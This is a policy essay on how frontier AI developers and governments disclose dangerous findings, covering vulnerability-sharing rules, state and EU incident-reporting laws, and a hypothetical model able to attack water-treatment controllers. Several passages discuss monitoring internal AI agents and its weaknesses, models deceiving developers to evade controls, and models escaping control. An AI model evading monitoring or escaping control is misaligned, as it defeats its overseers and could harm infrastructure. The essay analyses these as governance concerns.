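Britain heard about the December 2026 encryption findings from the US government. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports what he told journalists on 3 December, two days before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their role:

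- The discovery was new and valid, and it concerned algorithms now in use.
- It was separate from the theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that Anthropic had announced that Monday.
- There was no immediate threat, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. The prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

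Whitehouse's confirmation cleared up the confusion between the two findings. It was only partly independent, since the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which has worked closely with the NSA for decades. The NCSC also kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their move more than three years earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NCSC kept its timetable because it knows something reassuring or because it thinks large organisations cannot go faster.

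A country the Americans did not brief would be worse off. A hostile intelligence service may already have found the weaknesses, since the companies said they "have always existed" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). An uninformed ally would have to learn from the news that its encryption was weak, as Swedish officials did with Lotus Notes in 1997.

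### China's 48-hour rule and Alibaba Cloud

Chinese law largely determines whom a company must tell. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also restrict publishing details before a fix is ready, and forbid sharing information about undisclosed flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker.

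On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, emailed the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in Log4j. The foundation's volunteers maintain this free component, which programs use to record events, and a vast number of websites and business systems contained it. Chen had found that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The volunteers were preparing a fix when the flaw became widely known on 9 December, and attackers were soon scanning the internet for vulnerable machines.

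The ministry said it had learned of the flaw on 9 December from other organisations. It suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The company replied that its engineer had followed normal industry practice. But it admitted that it had not realised early enough how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve.

This is one of the clearest cases of a government punishing a company for keeping information from the state, even though Chen had told the people best placed to fix the flaw. The penalty was mild, and Alibaba Cloud may not have broken the 48-hour rule, which applies to makers of the affected product. The rules only encourage others who find flaws to report them. But Chinese companies could easily conclude that the ministry expected to hear about serious flaws promptly, even when the rules did not require it.

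If Alibaba Cloud had reported the flaw within 48 hours, the ministry would have known about it nearly two weeks before the public. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's reports also reached a branch of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations. Microsoft noticed in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rules had probably contributed. The timing fits that explanation, but the hackers may also have become better at finding flaws themselves.

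A company with engineers in both Beijing and California could face conflicting duties. Chinese law may require it to report a flaw in its product within two days. But American export law may require it to get a licence before sending controlled details to the Chinese government, and a licensing office is unlikely to decide within that time.

### How governments decide whether to keep a flaw

An attacker can use a software flaw until the manufacturer has written a fix and users have installed it. A government that learns of the flaw before then can protect its own networks, but its hacking units can also use the flaw to attack other networks. The United States and Britain both have such units, so a foreign company might hesitate to report to either.

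The US government decides which flaws to reveal through the vulnerabilities equities process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. It works roughly as follows:

- An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either revealing or keeping it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one working day.
- The other agencies have five working days to agree or object.
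- If they cannot reach a consensus, a board from ten departments and agencies votes. Its members include the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the Treasury and the Commerce Department.
- If the board decides to reveal the flaw, the government tells the manufacturer, within seven working days where possible. If it keeps the flaw, the board reviews the decision every year.

The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and whether the manufacturer can fix it. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations, and the effect on relations with companies and allies. It can also choose partial disclosure, such as telling allies in confidence or publishing a protective measure without describing the flaw.

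The case for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how soon someone else will find it. If the chance of that is *q* each year, the chance that the flaw is still secret after *n* years is (1 − *q*)^*n*. In 2017 RAND, a research organisation, estimated *q* at about 5.7 per cent for one collection of flaws, while Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put it at 15 to 20 per cent for others. The chance that a flaw is still secret after five years is about 75 per cent on the first estimate and 33 to 44 per cent on the second. AI has probably raised the rate of rediscovery a great deal since then. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in current encryption within months of each other, which makes it harder to justify keeping a flaw secret for years.

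Keeping a software flaw secret can also hurt allies. The NSA reportedly used one in Microsoft's Windows for more than five years before telling the company in early 2017, when it feared that the tool for exploiting the flaw had been stolen. Microsoft issued a fix in March, and an anonymous group published the tool in April. In May, attackers used the tool to spread the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals across England. The US and British governments later linked the attackers to North Korea.

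Outsiders cannot judge how well the process works. US intelligence officials reported that the government revealed 39 flaws under it in 2023, but they did not say how many it kept secret. Agreements with companies or foreign partners can also limit what officials may share, so a developer should find out what will happen to its report before signing such an agreement. Britain published a similar process in 2018, which presumes that flaws should be revealed.

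### Choosing whom to tell

The manufacturer can usually do more than any government about an ordinary software flaw, so Chen was right to contact Apache quickly. A dangerous AI model or a weak encryption algorithm is harder to deal with, because no single manufacturer can repair everything at risk.

A developer can tell only its home government, which can order its agencies to act and prosecute people who leak the secret. Leaks are also less likely when fewer people know. After the June order, this is the safest legal course for an American developer. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the White House's hope that limited access to advanced models would let Americans fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries caught up. But foreign hospitals and banks remain exposed in the meantime, and nobody outside can stop the home government from using what it has learned to attack others.

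If a developer informs several allied institutes instead of one, the others can catch mistakes and publish findings that the first would keep classified. Other governments also get an alternative to trusting either the company or Washington. However, each additional institute could leak information, and some allies have hacking agencies of their own. The arrangement also lasts only as long as the developer's home government permits it, as the AISI discovered in September.

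If a company notifies every government at the same moment, none gets a head start, and the company avoids choosing between its customers' countries. But hostile governments' hacking units also get the notice, so simultaneous notice is safest when a fix is ready to go out with it. If the company leaves out hostile states, it is only notifying a larger group of allies, and its private partners may still pass on the news. Intel reportedly told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government, about the Spectre and Meltdown chip flaws before they became public in January 2018. Nobody showed that Chinese officials had misused the information, but members of Congress demanded an explanation.

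Publishing the details is the only way to reach the small states, companies and independent researchers that no government would think to brief, and it lets them check whether the danger is real. It also prevents any intelligence agency from gaining an advantage by having the information to itself. But publication cannot be reversed, and criminals can act on the details quickly, as they did in the Log4j attacks.

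## What frontier developers should disclose, to whom and when

A developer that has decided which governments to trust must still decide what to tell them and when. These decisions are hardest for models the public has never used. Outsiders are unlikely to discover a danger in such a model, so its developer has little incentive to report one, and legislators have only recently begun to ask for such reports.

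### Models in use inside the company

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures about models that companies use for "privileged tasks". These tasks shape the company's own research or systems, and include writing training code, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining core infrastructure. Earlier papers covered only models unavailable outside the company. This paper also covers public models that do this work, because a model's mistake in training its successor matters just as much when customers can use that model too.

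| Category | What the company would disclose | Benefit | Main risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on research and coding tests, share of computing power used by internal models, abilities that public models lack | Outsiders notice sudden jumps in ability | Competitors learn its strategy and may speed up | Publish rounded figures, or publish after a delay |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human guidance, share of changes to training code that experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an accident might spread | Competitors can copy its methods | Publish a general description and give evaluators the details |
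| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to evade the monitoring | Publish how it trains models to behave, but share details of monitoring only through secure channels |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, planned responses to bad behaviour | Outsiders can judge the risk from insiders | Embarrassment, which may discourage the company from examining itself | Let outsiders review its practices in confidence |

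Outside experts have found faults that companies missed. David Rein of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risks, partly because they already publish similar information. Anthropic revealed that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and that it had stress-tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before deploying it widely inside the company. But companies choose what to volunteer, and one that let its models change training code without human review would probably be much less willing to say so.

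For companies that find the full list too burdensome, the paper picks out four items:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors its models for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Reports tied to product launches would miss research done between launches. To limit the work, a company could make each report only as long as the growth in risk justifies. If risk had barely grown since the previous report, the company would need to do little more than confirm that report.

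The proposal has two main weaknesses. The first, which the paper acknowledges, is that outsiders cannot easily verify a report without access to the models. METR has begun to address this with a risk assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. The second is that the proposal's remedy for almost every risk is to tell regulators or evaluators in confidence. Confidentiality protects a company from thieves and competitors, but not from officials who misuse the information or favour another company.

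### What the law requires

No federal law requires American AI companies to report dangerous incidents, but three states have passed similar laws that do. These laws cover developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how makers of general-purpose AI can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies may follow the code or show compliance in another way. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

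| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
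| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, likewise | 24 hours, likewise | No separate deadline |
| Regular private report | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same | Full report on a model by its launch, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models |
| What the company publishes | Safety framework, and a report at each launch | The same | The same, with the framework and a redacted annual audit from 2028 | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk |

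The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company must report four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control
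- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

New York and Illinois use essentially the same list. Only the last item can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so a company has no incident to report if it discovers in a test that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. California protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they warn the authorities about a serious danger. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company has no duty to report that danger, and that outside evaluators are not protected from retaliation.

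New York's deadline is shorter than most of the European ones, but the European code covers more events. If a model carried out a serious cyberattack and nobody was hurt, a company following the code would have five days to tell the AI Office. It would have two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, ten if someone died, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It would then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. New York might not require the company to report a harmless break-in unless the model had also deceived its developer.

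#### What stays confidential

California and Illinois exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public-records laws. New York provides a confidential channel for the summaries, and its office may share them with other agencies. The public cannot see individual reports unless someone chooses to release them. The states will produce annual reports of anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. There are so few frontier developers that officials may have to choose between a vague report and one in which readers can guess the company. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's office can also write rules requiring companies to publish information after an incident.

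Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted originals for five years. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor can read the originals, but the state receives a redacted copy of the audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

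The European AI Office gets more information than any of the states. Companies that follow the code give it the full report on each model, with no redactions unless a national security law requires them. An American secrecy order could therefore limit what the Office learns about an American model. California's law similarly gives way where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a private agreement could override a duty under the state law without Californians ever knowing.

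The fines are small for companies of this size. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any developer the law counts as "large". Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a company that expected a 10 per cent chance of discovery would treat a $1 million fine as an expected cost of $100,000. It would probably worry more about a scandal or a lawsuit.

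Companies can also negotiate how often they report. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, suggests that they consider asking New York to accept less frequent risk summaries. It adds that the state laws could be prime targets under President Trump's executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

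### Whether Congress would publish the rules

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. None has passed. Bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

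All three proposals would put the government's powers into a public statute, unlike the unpublished framework for early access. But a statute can give officials a power without specifying how they will use it, and the proposals differ in how much they would leave to private dealings with companies.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would make more information public. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, the July version included a public register of the largest developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also defined incidents more broadly than the states do, since three of its four triggers required no harm. However, Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company might not know how dangerous a model has to be before the regulator blocks it.

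Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The act would do the most to replace informal requests with official decisions, which companies could challenge in court. But if the regulator kept its criteria secret, a company would still struggle to show that a refusal was unfair.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators would see things that written reports leave out, but they would spend months working beside the people they were judging, and much of what they learned would probably stay private. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so the existing private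 arrangements could continue until at least mid-2028.

Dario Amodei's plan, which calls for resident evaluators, would turn Anthropic's current private promises to officials into duties for Anthropic and its competitors. The plan is an essay rather than a bill, and its effect on secrecy would depend on whether legislators required the government to publish its thresholds, the reasons for its decisions and some version of the evaluators' findings.

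A statute would also give approval rules a firmer legal basis than an executive order. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that courts would probably allow a licensing system for AI models even if the First Amendment protected the models, but that Congress would have to authorise it. They expect a law that classified AI research to be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Officials who want to suppress a scientific finding therefore have more reason to seek a private understanding than officials who want to delay a product.

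### Reasons to withhold and possible safeguards

Published rules do not require a company to publish everything it knows. Around the start of the Second World War, a group of physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, kept some of their nuclear fission research out of journals because they feared Nazi Germany would use it to build an atomic bomb. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, one withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it, and turned to heavy water, but they never had enough of it for their key experiments. Telling only the home government may have been the right choice then. But it worked partly because the Germans had made a mistake, and a developer cannot count on its competitors' mistakes.

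#### Stolen secrets

Every confidential report creates another copy that a spy could steal. A company can reduce this risk by writing separate versions for different readers. The public version might say that a model can break into a certain class of system, the regulator's version could add the test results, and only a few cleared specialists would see the method. An Illinois law lets companies make auditors read sensitive documents on the premises, without copying or removing them. Government evaluators could work the same way, although this would make it harder for them to compare companies.

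Companies can use separate versions as an excuse to tell the public nothing. It would help to have written criteria that, for example, allow a company to withhold details that would make an attack easier, but not the fact that a safeguard failed. An outside auditor could compare the versions and report any omission the criteria don't allow.

#### Misuse by the state

An intelligence agency could use a reported capability to attack other countries. Officials could also use their power over a model's release for political ends. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine the Trump administration secretly demanding that a company change what its model says as a condition of release. That is speculation, but if the framework is unpublished, outsiders would have little chance of discovering such a demand.

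The easiest safeguard is for the developer to announce publicly that it has made a private report. The notice could give the date, the recipients and the general kind of danger without describing the method. Journalists and legislators would then know to ask about the report, and officials could not later claim they were never warned. The notice would not show what an agency does with the report. To check that, someone outside the executive branch, such as a congressional committee with cleared staff, would have to read both the report and the government's response.

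If even the notice would help attackers, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody could recover the report from the code if the company mixed in enough random data. When the company released the report, anyone could repeat the calculation and confirm that the text had not changed since the company published the code. This would settle disputes about dates, such as the one over the December encryption findings, but only if the company eventually released the report.

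#### Favouritism

Officials who know about every company's unreleased models could unfairly delay one and clear another. Written criteria make this harder, especially if the government also publishes when each review began and ended. A judge could check whether officials applied the criteria equally to two companies, reading classified evidence in private if necessary.

The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on an AI model, whatever legal power officials use, and suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. Covering every legal power is important because a new licensing law would achieve little if the Commerce Department could avoid it by sending an is-informed letter. But court review takes time, and a company may lose its market while it waits. If restrictions expired after a few weeks unless officials justified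 them to a judge, the government would bear more of the burden of delay.

#### Lost competitive position

A disclosure could show competitors that a company has found a better training method or moved most of its computing power to internal research. Charnock and colleagues worry that such news could also make competitors speed up their own research. Rounding figures and delaying publication reduce both risks. Requiring every large developer to disclose also helps, because each company then learns about the others in return for what it reveals.

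A delay in disclosure needs an end date that the company cannot extend on its own. Otherwise the company could withhold any embarrassing result as commercially sensitive until nobody cared about it. Some companies may fear damage to their reputation rather than to their competitive position. A delay does not prevent that damage, and it should not, because customers have a fair interest in knowing which developers have poor safeguards.

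### An example: a model that can break into water systems

Suppose that in February 2027 a large American AI company, which also sells its models in Europe, is testing an unreleased model that its engineers already use to write code. The testers discover that the model can take control of a common type of industrial controller used in water-treatment plants by exploiting previously unknown flaws. No model has done this before. The test ran on isolated equipment, and nobody was harmed.

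The table sets out a reasonable course of action. "Law" means a legal duty, "practice" means something companies or institutes already do voluntarily, and "proposal" means a step that is currently neither required nor customary.

| | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Short warning to the federal AI testers and cybersecurity agency (practice) | Full test results, with comparisons to public models (practice) | Summaries of internal risk to the three states (law), and a request for a written decision on release (proposal) |
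| Allied institutes | The kind of danger, after checking with US officials (practice) | Access to test the model (practice) | Publication of their own findings (practice) |
| Affected firms | Details of the flaws to the controllers' manufacturers (practice) | Protective measures to water companies (practice) | Technical details, if fixes are in place (practice) |
| Public | Nothing yet | Notice that the company has made a private report (proposal) | A report on internal models (proposal), and a risk summary if the model goes on sale (law) |

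#### Day 1

The company has no legal duty to report the finding on the first day, because the test caused no harm and the model did not deceive anyone. It should still warn the government, since officials may take the finding worse if they hear about it from a business partner, as they did with Fable 5. The first message can briefly describe what the model did, how many people can use it, and how the company has restricted access. It should separate what the testers observed from what they only suspect.

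The manufacturers need more detail, because only they can repair the controllers. But if one of them is Chinese, it must report the flaws to its government within 48 hours. The developer might first ask the American cybersecurity agency to prepare protective measures, so that water plants are not exposed once the Chinese government knows how to attack them.

The developer can tell the allied institutes immediately that the danger concerns water systems, but sending technical details abroad may require an export licence. It could share those details much sooner if it had agreed on a procedure with the US government beforehand.

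The legal position would be different if the model had escaped from the test and damaged a real plant. The European code, which covers incidents throughout a model's life, would give the company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption. If the company had lost control of the model and people were injured as a result, it would have to report within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. If there were an imminent danger to life, the company would have to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

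#### Day 15

By now the company should have run the same test on its own public model and on its competitors' models. If those models can do the same thing, holding back the new model will not protect the water plants, and everyone needs to hurry with the repairs. If the company's public model can do it, the European code may require an updated risk report, because the assessment that justified selling that model could be wrong.

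Britain's AI Security Institute could check the results independently if Washington allows it. Water companies should receive practical instructions, such as disconnecting certain controllers from the internet, even if the manufacturers have not finished repairs.

In the public notice, the company could then say that it has found that an unreleased model can attack some industrial equipment, that it told the US government on a given date, and that operators will hear from their suppliers. The company should also say what the finding does not affect, which the first official warning about encryption in December 2026 left out. If the notice would direct attackers to equipment that nobody can yet protect, the company should use vaguer wording or wait, and record its reason for an auditor.

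#### Day 90

The company will normally have sent each of the three states at least one summary of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The summary may not have to mention the water systems, because the states ask about risks from internal use and the company could argue that the real danger is misuse by future customers. The better reading is that the summary should include the finding, because a model that writes the company's code and can attack infrastructure might carry out such an attack if it escaped control. State regulators could settle this with one sentence of guidance.

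If the company launches the model, the three states require it to publish a summary of its risk assessment. In Europe, the company would give the AI Office the full report. If it keeps the model for internal use, no law requires it to tell the public about the finding. The 90-day report that Charnock and colleagues recommend would add most in this case, since it would show that the company was still using the model, for which tasks and with what safeguards.

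Federal officials may by then have asked the company to delay the launch. The company should ask them for a written request that gives their reasons, an end date and the legal power they would use if it refused. They might decline, because no current rule obliges them to answer. If the manufacturers have not repaired the controllers, the company should keep the technical details private for longer, but it can still publish the rest of its report and the date when it will reconsider releasing them.
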